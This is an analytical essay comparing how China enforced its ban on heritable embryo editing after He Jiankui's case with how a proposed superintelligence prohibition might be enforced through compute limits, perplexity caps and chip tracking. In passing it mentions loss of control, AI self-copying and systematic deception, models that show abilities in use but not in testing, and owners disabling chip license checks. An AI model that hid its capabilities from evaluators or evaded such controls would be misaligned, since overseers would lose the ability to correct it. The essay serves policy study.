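# How enforcing a ban on superintelligence would differ from enforcing the ban on gene-edited babies

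## He Jiankui's case and the call to ban superintelligence

Heritable genome editing means deliberately altering the DNA of an egg, sperm cell or embryo, so the resulting child carries the change and can pass it on. Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would substantially outperform humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. No country permits heritable editing, but none has banned superintelligence. More than 70,000 people have signed a call to prohibit its development until scientists agree it can be done safely and the public wants it.

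Supporters of a ban on superintelligence sometimes cite embryo editing as proof that restraint can work. In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced that he had made the first gene-edited babies. Scientists around the world condemned him, the Chinese authorities halted his research within days, and thirteen months later a court sent him to prison. But nobody intervened until two children had been born, which weakens the precedent. How much of it could apply to a company or government building superintelligence depends on which rule He Jiankui broke, what he needed, who noticed, and what he stood to gain.

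### Editing an embryo during IVF

Heritable editing adds a step to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), an ordinary fertility treatment. A doctor collects eggs from the woman. An embryologist fertilises them in a laboratory dish, often by injecting a single sperm into each egg, and grows the embryos for several days. A doctor then places an embryo in the uterus, a step called embryo transfer.

To edit the embryo, the embryologist gives the egg another injection around the time of fertilisation. He Jiankui used CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that biologists adapted in 2012 from a bacterial immune system. It has a protein that cuts DNA and a short strand of RNA that guides the protein to a chosen sequence. The cell often repairs the cut imperfectly, and the resulting error can disable a gene. *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy* quotes He's announcement of the births, in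 which he described the injection as sending in "a little bit of protein and instructions for a gene surgery".

Before transferring an embryo, the embryologist removes one or more cells and reads their DNA to check whether the edit worked and whether the protein also cut in the wrong place. On the third day an embryo has only six to eight cells, and embryologists commonly take one. That cell is a poor guide to the rest if the editing molecules changed some cells and missed others, which biologists call mosaicism. *International regulatory landscape and integration of corrective genome editing* gives a range of 15 to 80 per cent for the share of embryos affected. A clean test result therefore leaves a good deal of doubt about the child.

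Every step up to the test can be done in a research laboratory with embryos that nobody means to implant. Transferring an embryo to a uterus turns the work into an attempt to have an edited child. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) uses "germline" for the laboratory work and "heritable" for editing embryos that are then transferred. Many older documents are easy to misread because they use "germline editing" for both. The paper cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries, in which eleven allowed the laboratory work, none allowed heritable editing, and 70 had clear policies against heritable editing.

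### From the first team to the verdict

He Jiankui was a physicist by training and had no medical qualification. He had earned a doctorate in biophysics at Rice University in Texas and held a research post at Stanford. In 2012 he returned to China to join the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, where he also founded a DNA-sequencing company.

He Jiankui targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells, to try to make children resistant to infection later in life. He recruited couples in which the husband had HIV and the wife did not. The edit was not needed to protect the children from their fathers' infection, because his team also used sperm washing, a standard procedure that removes the virus before fertilisation.

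Xinhua's *Guangdong releases preliminary investigation result of gene-edited babies* (2019) reports that investigators in Guangdong province dated the start of the project to June 2016, when He began to organise a team that included some foreign members. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019), a report in *Science*, gives the fullest chronology of what followed. On 7 March 2017 He applied to a private maternity hospital in Shenzhen for ethical approval. The form came back with seven signatures, but the hospital later denied that its ethics committee had met on the matter, and the court eventually found that He had forged the review documents.

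Recruitment began that same month through an AIDS advocacy group in Beijing, and on 10 June 2017 the first two couples attended a 50-minute consent meeting at the university. Six more couples joined later. The first Associated Press story, by Marilynn Marchione, reported seven couples, probably because one of the eight dropped out. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so He arranged for other people to take the volunteers' blood tests.

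A first attempt at embryo transfer failed. By April 2018, He Jiankui was telling confidants that a woman was pregnant. Of the seven couples who stayed in the trial, five never conceived.

Sources disagree about when the twins, whom He called Lulu and Nana, were born, though the date doesn't affect the comparison with AI. Cohen puts the birth in October 2018, a month before the news broke. Marchione wrote at the time that they were born "this month", meaning November, and *Human genome editing*, a later paper on preventing rogue experiments, also gives November. October is more likely, because Cohen had months longer to check and spoke at length to the publicist who was living in Shenzhen and working for He that autumn.

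He planned to go public a month or two after an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong, together with a journal article. But on 25 November 2018 (26 November in China), *MIT Technology Review* reported the trial, based on an entry in a public registry. He responded by announcing the twins in videos on YouTube. On 28 November he spoke at the summit for 20 minutes and took questions for 40. His slides showed that one girl did not have the edit in both copies of the gene, so by his own reckoning she would not be protected. He also disclosed that a second woman was pregnant.

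*Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reports that neither twin carries the 32-letter deletion that gives some people natural resistance to HIV, and that the procedure left unintended changes elsewhere in their genomes. The summit's organisers had already criticised the procedure on the day of the talk, writing in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) that even if the edits proved real, it "was irresponsible and failed to conform with international norms".

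The next day, 29 November, the Chinese authorities suspended He's research. On 21 January 2019 the Guangdong investigators published their preliminary findings and the university dismissed him. The second woman gave birth in 2019, probably around August; the court confirmed a third child's birth but gave no date.

On 30 December 2019, the Nanshan District People's Court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about 430,000 US dollars. He and two colleagues had pleaded guilty to illegal medical practice, and the judges had closed the hearing to protect the families' privacy. Accounts of the colleagues' sentences conflict, and some give both men 18 months. China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019), which relays the court's announcement, reports two years and a fine of 1 million yuan for Zhang Renli, and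 18 months with a two-year reprieve and a fine of 500,000 yuan for Qin Jinzhou. Radio Free Asia's *China Jails Scientist Who Gene-Edited Babies, Two Medical Researchers*, citing a notice on the Supreme People's Court website, describes Qin's sentence as suspended, so only He and Zhang went to prison.

Zhang had injected the embryos. Qin was an embryologist at He's university, and the trial's registry entry listed Qin as the applicant. An unpublished manuscript on the experiment listed ten authors, but only He, Zhang and Qin had been penalized by the time of the verdict, according to Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*. The health ministry also barred the three from working with reproductive technology for life, and the science ministry barred them from applying for research money. He Jiankui left prison in April 2022.

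### The Chinese rules already in force

For fifteen years, China's written rules had prohibited what He Jiankui did. In 2003 a team that included the fertility doctor John Zhang reported that it had established a pregnancy in a Chinese woman by moving the nuclei of one fertilised egg into another. None of the three fetuses survived to birth. According to *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs*, the Ministry of Health responded with new guidelines for fertility clinics. These prohibited nuclear transfer and, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*, manipulating the genomes of human gametes, zygotes or embryos for reproduction. In the same year, the science and health ministries issued ethical principles for stem cell research, which prohibited scientists from keeping research embryos beyond 14 days or implanting a genetically modified embryo in a human uterus.

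Xinhua, the state news agency, could therefore report that the work was "explicitly banned", but Chen and her co-authors write that China had no explicit and legally binding rules on altering the human genome at the time. These statements are compatible because ministries had issued the prohibitions as guidelines, and the 2003 principles carried no specific charge or sentence. Zou and her colleagues point out that people who broke such administrative rules usually received a warning or a notice of criticism.

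Prosecutors therefore charged the three defendants under Article 336 of the Criminal Law, which punishes people who practise medicine without a licence. None of the three was qualified to work as a doctor. If He had been a licensed fertility specialist, the same charge would presumably have been much harder to bring, although a Peking University law professor quoted in Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) said that qualified doctors must not break the rules either. The ban that people now hold up as a model had no criminal penalty of its own until December 2020, after the trial, when China's legislature made illegal genome editing and cloning of embryos a specific crime with a maximum of seven years in prison.

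### What superintelligence is and how a developer might train it

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers set through training. A program gives the model text, images and other data, or tasks to attempt, measures how far each output falls short, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next one. After an enormous number of these adjustments, the model can write, program or reason in ways that nobody specified by hand. Developers call the whole computation a training run.

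The size of a training run is the amount of computing power it uses, called compute and counted in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. The largest runs use many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, each equal to the performance of one H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia. The finished model is a file, which its owner can copy and run many times.

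It is not yet known whether scaling up or modifying this method will lead to superintelligence. Many leading AI companies say they aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade. Their critics worry most about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. They also fear mass economic displacement, threats to national security and human extinction.

### Two bans with conditions attached

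In December 2015 the national science academies of the United States, Britain and China, with the US National Academy of Medicine, held a three-day summit on gene editing in Washington. In the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015), the summit's twelve-member organising committee concluded that any clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible "unless and until" scientists had resolved the relevant questions of safety and efficacy and there was "broad societal consensus about the appropriateness of the proposed application". The committee also wanted regulators to oversee any eventual use and asked for a regular review of the question. It said laboratory research on edited embryos could go ahead if nobody used the embryos to start a pregnancy.

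Ten years later, a campaign group used much the same structure, knowingly or not. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from new technology, published its one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and the result controllable, and when the public strongly supports going ahead. The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind current AI, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, political strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. By mid-2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

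Each text contains a consensus condition, a clause that keeps a ban in force until experts agree on safety and the public accepts the activity, but the wording differs in ways that matter for enforcement. The 2015 committee asked for the safety problems to be solved, whereas the 2025 signatories ask for scientists to agree that development will be safe, which a survey could in principle settle. The 2015 condition also applies to each "proposed application", so regulators could approve editing for one grave inherited disease and still refuse it for everything else. The call on superintelligence does not distinguish between applications. The 2015 committee also encouraged research up to the point of pregnancy, while the 2025 signatories want to stop development itself.

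Superintelligence has no settled definition. The preamble to the statement refers to systems that "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), uses the phrase "most cognitive tasks", a considerably lower bar. It also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, who describes the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell sees it as a demand for adequate safety measures, which would make it closer to a licensing rule that requires developers to prove their measures are adequate.

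The second condition, public acceptance, seems far from met. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 per cent of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence before scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll came from the campaign's organisers, so the exact share deserves some caution.

Neither document is legally binding. But many countries had already prohibited heritable editing before 2015, and China has since written the consensus condition into official guidance. In July 2024 a subcommittee of its national ethics committee ruled out all clinical research on heritable editing until researchers had resolved questions of safety and effectiveness and there was broad social consensus. By contrast, as of December 2026 no state has enacted the prohibition that the call on superintelligence seeks, and no treaty contains one.

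### Who might break a ban on superintelligence

There is no ban on superintelligence, so a defector, meaning a party that continues a banned project while others hold back, is still hypothetical. It could be a company that keeps training stronger models after its rivals have stopped, a state that signs an agreement but continues the work in a military laboratory, or a team inside a company or government that keeps working after its superiors have ordered a halt.

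He Jiankui's project looks most like the work of a team acting without state backing. Guangdong's investigators concluded that he had financed and organised it himself, according to the National Health Commission's *NHC responds to investigation result of gene edited babies research* (2019), and his university said it had known nothing about it. But the Harvard geneticist George Church told Cohen he found it inconceivable that the work had surprised the Chinese government, and Chen Bingzhong, a former head of the China Institute of Health Education, told Radio Free Asia that He could not have got so far without backing. No public evidence has settled the point. The answer matters for the comparison because it is easier for a state to punish a scientist who embarrassed it than to restrain its own project.

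Enforcing either ban requires a point at which lawful work becomes a violation, and outsiders must be able to recognise that point. A project needs skilled people, equipment and supplies, and if only a few suppliers control something essential (a chokepoint), they can refuse to provide it. Someone also has to discover that the project exists. In arms control and AI policy, the methods for checking that parties are keeping an agreement are called verification. Much depends on the detection lag, the time between the start of a forbidden project and its discovery. A late discovery may still help a great deal if the harm is slow or reversible, but very little if the harm is fast and irreversible. Penalties such as He's three years in prison have to be large enough to matter compared with what a violator hopes to gain. Long before any court is involved, colleagues, funders and journals can make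 a project harder to carry out if enough of them believe the danger is real.

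## What counts as breaking each ban

### Embryo transfer as the legal line

Under most rules on heritable editing, the breach is transferring an edited embryo. Every transfer has a date, a place and a patient, and the embryo either has edited DNA or does not. The crime China's legislature created in 2020 is implanting an edited human embryo, so a scientist who only edits one in the lab does not commit it. The eleven countries that allowed laboratory work in the 2020 survey made the same distinction.

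Scientists had settled on much the same line in March 2015, nine months before the Washington summit. Eighteen authors, including the CRISPR pioneer Jennifer Doudna, published a call in *Science* to "strongly discourage" attempts at germline modification "for clinical application in humans" while scientists and governments discussed the implications. The law professor Hank Greely, one of the eighteen, explained his reading of those words in Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar*. He took "clinical application" to mean making babies, as opposed to doing research, so the call covered enhancement as well as treatment. He thought it did not cover work on cell lines, eggs, sperm or embryos in a dish. He accepted, though, that some reasonable people consider such embryos human beings, and he would have discouraged experiments on them until there had been a wider debate. He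 also read the call as covering any editing tool, including successors to CRISPR.

Even this line needed an exception, for diseases that women carry in their mitochondria, small structures in the cell that have their own DNA. Doctors can give the child healthy mitochondria from a donor. The change is heritable, but the 2015 paper expressly excluded it. Greely admired how Britain handled the exception, with a long public discussion, a free vote in Parliament, and then a regulator that licenses particular clinics. The exception did not make the rule unclear, because a regulator can easily tell whether a clinic has a licence.

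A rule that depends on purpose is harder to apply. *Human Germline Interventions* (Hildt, 2016) cites Article 13 of the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine as an example of the Western consensus. The article allows changes to the human genome only for preventive, diagnostic or therapeutic purposes, and only if they do not aim to alter the DNA of descendants. A scientist with an edited embryo in a dish can deny having that aim, but the denial is hard to believe once the embryo has been transferred to a uterus.

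The condition for transferring an edited embryo has changed since 2015, but nobody disputed what a transfer was. *The trust game*, a commentary on the CRISPR babies, describes how the American academies changed their position in 2017. Until then they had ruled out heritable editing as long as the risks were unclear. Afterwards they would allow it if scientists could assess the risks more reliably, although nobody had yet agreed on the criteria. In 2018 the organisers of the Hong Kong summit said it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards clinical trials, in a statement that Zou and colleagues quote. He Jiankui published five ethical principles of his own a few days before he announced the twins.

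A limit can also hold without following any natural break. Embryos develop continuously, and people chose the 14-day limit on growing them for research, but embryologists can apply it by counting days, whatever they think of the reasons for it. Critics of embryo research warned early on that any permission would lead to later and later limits. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* answers that moving a limit once does not prove that it will keep moving, but concedes that a change might reduce public confidence, because supporters of research have so often pointed to the limit as a safeguard.

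### Defining a ban by its outcome

Superintelligence is defined by what a finished system can do, so nobody can confirm that a system qualifies until someone has built it. OpenAI went from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-6.2 in 2026 through a series of lawful products. If a later model in such a series turned out to be superintelligent, its developer might have made it in much the same way as the previous one, but with more chips, better data or an improved method. That process has no step comparable to moving an embryo from a dish to a uterus.

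Some campaigners have tried to define what a ban covers by the outcome they fear. Hernández's post on the forum LessWrong, *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025), gives a lawyer's reasons for thinking that this cannot work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at a human level across all cognitive tasks, and many researchers expect it to arrive before superintelligence. Hernández kept meeting proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. She points out that if extinction is what triggers the law, nobody will be left to enforce it.

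Hernández's remedy is strict liability, which she borrows from other fields of law. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security whether or not anyone deliberately broke in, and an American exporter who supplies restricted software without a licence commits an offence whatever the intention. She wants to apply the same rule to the precursors of a dangerous system, and offers as illustrations the ability to copy itself, gather resources or deceive people systematically. Her model is nuclear arms control, with its figures of 8 kilograms of plutonium and 25 of highly enriched uranium. The parallel is looser than she makes it, since international inspectors use those figures to measure how much material could make a bomb, and the treaties do not ban those quantities as such.

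Hernández was partly answering *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, in which a writer using the name TsviBT asked whether a vague definition would make a ban fail, given how many vague definitions courts already work with. She replies that society can cope with a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, and that the threat of prison discourages people from testing where the line is. She expects an AGI ban to resemble the EU's AI Act, which prohibits companies from selling or using certain systems, lets them build the same systems internally, and relies mainly on fines. Companies would then treat the ban as multinationals treat tax law, following its wording while defeating most of its purpose.

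Her readers disagreed about how much precision would help. One said most AGI bans they had heard proposed already relied on limits to training compute or chips, and Hernández conceded she had been thinking mainly of advocacy. Another compared detailed definitions to the American ban on assault weapons, which they thought had largely failed because it regulated features that had little to do with how dangerous a rifle was. That reader would prefer the leaders of the United States and China to publish a list of forbidden acts and add that any new route to superintelligence is also forbidden. Hernández doubted this would hold up against company lawyers, who work from the written text. People who helped draft the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI had told her that successive versions grew weaker as the companies due to sign it sent in comments.

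The best counterexample, from a reader in Tokyo, is Japan's tax authority, which keeps its rules ambiguous and decides for itself when a scheme has violated the spirit of the law. It also publishes answers to companies' questions, but these don't bind it if somebody exploits a loophole in bad faith. The reader says it sanctions aggressive tax planning far more often than Western authorities do, and an AI authority could work the same way. But a tax inspector examines a scheme that already exists and knows how much money is at stake, while an AI regulator would have to judge before training what a model would be able to do.

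Another reader proposed banning any system unless its developer can show it to be incapable. Someone replied that, by the same logic, a glass of tap water would count as a nuclear weapon.

Part of Hernández's objection doesn't apply to the 2025 call for a prohibition, because the call's preamble refers to performance on cognitive tasks, which testers can measure well before anyone dies. But they still need a trained model to test, as they would when testing for Hernández's precursor abilities. A model might also not show an ability in testing that it later shows in use.

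### A limit on training compute

Hernández worried that policymakers would settle for limits on compute because compute is the easiest thing to measure. The most detailed draft of a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), does limit compute, but not only because it is easy to measure. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that wants development halted, and they wrote the draft to show what the prohibition in the 2025 call could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of new training runs.

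The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from the coalition, which would then monitor them. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring, and people could keep using existing models.

Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous. They chose a low limit because they think the damage from setting it too high would be enormous. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and that gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about 5 × 10^24. The draft would have banned training either one, though neither is anywhere near superintelligent. Scher and colleagues want to stop this early partly because once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to police everyone who runs it as well as everyone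 who trains models, which is far more intrusive. They also want to stop before AI can automate AI research, since such a system could find training methods that need less compute.

The main weakness of any fixed compute limit is that training methods improve. The draft relies on an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. On that trend, a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 within the 10^24 FLOP limit about fifteen months after its release, when the compute needed would have fallen roughly fourfold. After a little more than four years it would have fallen a hundredfold, and a run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, would produce what a run at the prohibited level produces now. The 14-day rule doesn't have this problem, because an embryo's stage of development at fourteen days doesn't change from year to year.

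Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, equal to roughly two years' progress. Scher and colleagues' draft would therefore also prohibit work on algorithms that makes general-purpose AI more capable and work that undermines verification, while exempting narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Anyone with permission for a medium-sized run would have to use approved training methods, and an inspector who found a new method would have evidence of forbidden research. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it as unavoidable.

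The 2015 summit committee could encourage laboratory editing because no experiment in a dish changes what counts as a transfer. Publishing a better AI training method, however, changes what every lawful training run can produce. The compute limit also depends on AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computation, whereas Greely could read the 2015 call as covering any editing tool. According to the proposal itself, the agreement would not hold if another approach to AI reached the same abilities with much less compute.

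The limit would stop a lot of harmless work, including an ordinary commercial successor to DeepSeek-R1, but it would miss cheap improvements that developers make after the main training run. One of Hernández's readers recalled that university researchers could add reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000 about four months after OpenAI announced o1-preview, an early "reasoning" model that works through a problem at length before answering. The draft mentions OpenAI's reasoning models as an early sign that a model's ability may now depend less on the compute used to train it.

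### Measuring the model by its perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring the model instead of the training run. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues for using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers train a language model in two broad stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, they reward it for solving tasks, following instructions and so on. Perplexity applies to the pretrained model, before reinforcement learning.

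A developer calculates perplexity by running the model on text that was not in its training data and recording the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The average of the logarithms of those probabilities, with the sign reversed, is the log-perplexity, which engineers also call the loss. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave each a quarter would have 4, so a lower perplexity is better.

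Pachocki believes that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects "further transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, but says he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 30 November that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, were also calling for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up. These limits would pace the development of superintelligence, while the 2025 call would prohibit it. Both policies need a line that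 companies can recognise.

A limit based on perplexity would not loosen as algorithms improve, as a compute limit does. If a new algorithm predicts equally well with a third of the compute, the FLOP count drops but the perplexity stays the same. OpenAI's published figures also show a faster improvement in prediction that might not show up in a count of operations. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, reports that log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The sample is small, and Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement.

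Perplexity would have worked badly as a legal limit on OpenAI's past models, though. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, score nearly the same. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between them came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model that scores close to GPT-5.5. A cap set just beyond GPT-4's score would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2.

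Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic splits words into many more tokens than OpenAI does. The later pieces of a word are usually easy to guess, so Anthropic's models get a lower perplexity per token and would look closer to any shared limit. Measuring perplexity per character would fix this distortion, but the companies would still have to agree on a common test text and keep it out of everyone's training data.

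A cap would probably slow progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on an index of general ability still rose 52 per cent as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75 per cent). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models, especially if a cap left later training as the only way to improve them.

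Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, thinks a cap would have that effect. He is Anthropic's chief science officer, and on 4 December he published his company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing a limit on it, because it leaves out much of what makes a model capable, developers could easily game it, and the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A developer might, for instance, leave material resembling the test out of pretraining and teach it in the second stage. Kaplan has a commercial interest here, since a crude per-token cap would bind Anthropic before OpenAI, but OpenAI's curve and Ivanov's estimate both support his first objection.

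Outsiders can estimate the size of a training run from the number of chips and how long they ran, but they cannot calculate a model's perplexity without access to the model. A regulator who relied on perplexity would therefore depend on the developer for evidence. Perplexity and tests of ability would be more useful for deciding when to lower a compute limit than for defining the offence.

A training run is the closest equivalent in AI development to an embryo transfer. A company starts one on a particular day, in specific data centres, and cannot do so by accident. The legal limit on a run's size would be arbitrary in a way that a ban on embryo transfer is not, and governments would have to keep lowering it, but they could apply it before anyone knew what the model could do. He Jiankui's first embryo transfer broke the rules even though it produced no child. A ban on superintelligence would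 likewise have to make a training run an offence as soon as it passed the limit, and the ban's supporters would have to defend punishing some companies for models that would have harmed nobody.

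## What each project needs and who can refuse to supply it

An embryo transfer and an oversized training run both depend on things that other people supply. A government can therefore act before either takes place, and a supplier who refuses can stop a project before it breaks any rule. He Jiankui needed help from a handful of people, some of whom never learned what he was doing. A company training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, needs tens of thousands of chips, which very few manufacturers make.

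### What He Jiankui needed

The editing molecules were the easiest thing to get. Laboratories order the cutting protein and the guide RNA from catalogues, usually for a few hundred dollars, to edit cells, mice and crops. A seller would have had no reason to question an order aimed at CCR5, because researchers had already disabled that gene in adult HIV patients' own immune cells. Carroll, a biochemist who attended both the 2015 and 2018 summits, cites a 2014 trial of this kind in *Rewriting Nature* and describes what He Jiankui did as a "relatively simple modification" to standard IVF.

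He Jiankui could not do the injections himself, so he relied on Zhang Renli for them and on Qin Jinzhou as embryologist. Either could have refused, but many others have the same skills, since embryologists inject single eggs every day in ordinary fertility treatment. Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), said on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026) that tens of thousands of people could do germline engineering "single-handedly". That is plausible for the work in the dish, but even a very skilled embryologist needs a clinic and a doctor to collect eggs from a woman and later transfer an embryo to her uterus.

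The couples had a strong reason to agree, because Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction and the trial offered it to them. One couple apparently withdrew, and the trial went on without them. The AIDS group in Beijing could have refused to help recruit volunteers, but He would probably have found them another way.

The people responsible for refusing to help He Jiankui never got a proper chance to do so. He forged the ethics approval, so the hospital's committee had no application to reject. He sent other people to give blood in the volunteers' place, so the laboratory had no HIV result to report. The court found that he and his colleagues also misled the doctors, who transferred embryos into two women without knowing they had been edited. An edited embryo looks like any other under a microscope, and a doctor who trusts the paperwork and the embryologist has no reason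 to sequence its DNA. His university could also have stopped him, but he had been on unpaid leave since February 2018.

All of these checks relied on information that He Jiankui or his team supplied. A hospital that had telephoned its own ethics committee, or a clinic that let only its own staff handle embryos, would probably have caught him. This is a reason to put the control at the clinic. Governments can do little about catalogue reagents or a skill that thousands of people use lawfully, but they do license fertility clinics. China had about 500 licensed centres at the time, and any that lost its licence would also have lost its ordinary IVF business. Carroll expects clinical editing to need specialised facilities for the foreseeable future and wants regulators to suppress "unauthorized uses by rogue actors" in the meantime.

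### What a frontier training run needs

AI companies train their largest models on chips built to do enormous numbers of multiplications in parallel. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research group Epoch AI, describes these chips as the most important physical input to AI and reports that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, manufactures almost all of them. TSMC makes chips that other firms design.

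Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon dominate AI chip design. Epoch AI found that in 2025 they used more than 90 per cent, by value, of the world's supply of two scarce inputs. One is high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The other is the advanced packaging that joins memory and processor into one unit. According to Scher and colleagues, two or three companies dominate the memory business, and probably only two or three factories can run the process used to make most AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on the silicon. China is building its own supply chain and already produces some notable AI chips, but it has not yet displaced any of these firms.

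In principle, Nvidia could refuse to sell chips, TSMC to manufacture them and ASML to deliver chipmaking machines. The chip designers would be the least reliable, because one of them, Google, trains its Gemini models on its own chips and shouldn't be expected to cut off its own supply. TSMC is a better control point because it builds no frontier models, but it gets much of its revenue from these designers and would need a government to order it to stop. Taiwan's disputed status complicates that. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement without signing it, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

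A developer also needs a building, electricity and staff. One H100 chip draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A power company, a data-centre landlord or the staff could refuse. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to frontier AI research, which is about the number Bourgon gives for germline editing. But an AI researcher can do less alone, because even a dissenter who leaves with all the necessary knowledge cannot train a frontier model without the chips.

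One weakness of relying on chip suppliers is that a refusal stops only the next purchase. By January 2026 the world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). A company that already has 100,000 chips can keep using them for years without asking Nvidia or TSMC for anything. He Jiankui, by contrast, needed new eggs, another willing woman and another doctor for every attempt, so people could refuse him each time.

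The other weakness is that a chip seller cannot tell from an order what the buyer will compute, just as He Jiankui's doctors could not tell that the embryos had been edited. Bourgon describes a possible remedy, in which a chip would need a licence that expired unless its owner renewed it online every month or so. The supplier could then refuse after the sale as well as before it. Bourgon says that most of this is possible on current chips, and that the hard part is preventing a determined owner from disabling the licence check. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for developing mechanisms that could withstand a capable state.

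### Tracking chips and the 16-chip limit

Since the locks are not ready, the draft agreement relies on knowing where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, every member state would find all AI chip clusters above a certain size on its territory, move them into declared facilities or start monitoring them in place, and submit a register of their locations, types and serial numbers. Each state would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The chips would still belong to their owners. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction, so that owners could not write off chips and secretly repair them.

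The same system would cover new chips. Monitors would track them from the production of memory and processors to installation in a declared data centre, and any plant they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to countries outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues would restrict chipmaking equipment more tightly, because a country could join, build up its factories and then leave.

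The size limit is 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would just fit within the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. The definition also covers chips in different places if their owner connects them to work together, and it caps their combined memory.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 by working backwards from the training limits. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so they don't sustain that peak. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half the peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. That gives about 989 trillion useful operations per second, or roughly 10^15. A developer who had to use 16-bit numbers would need twice as long as the estimates that follow.

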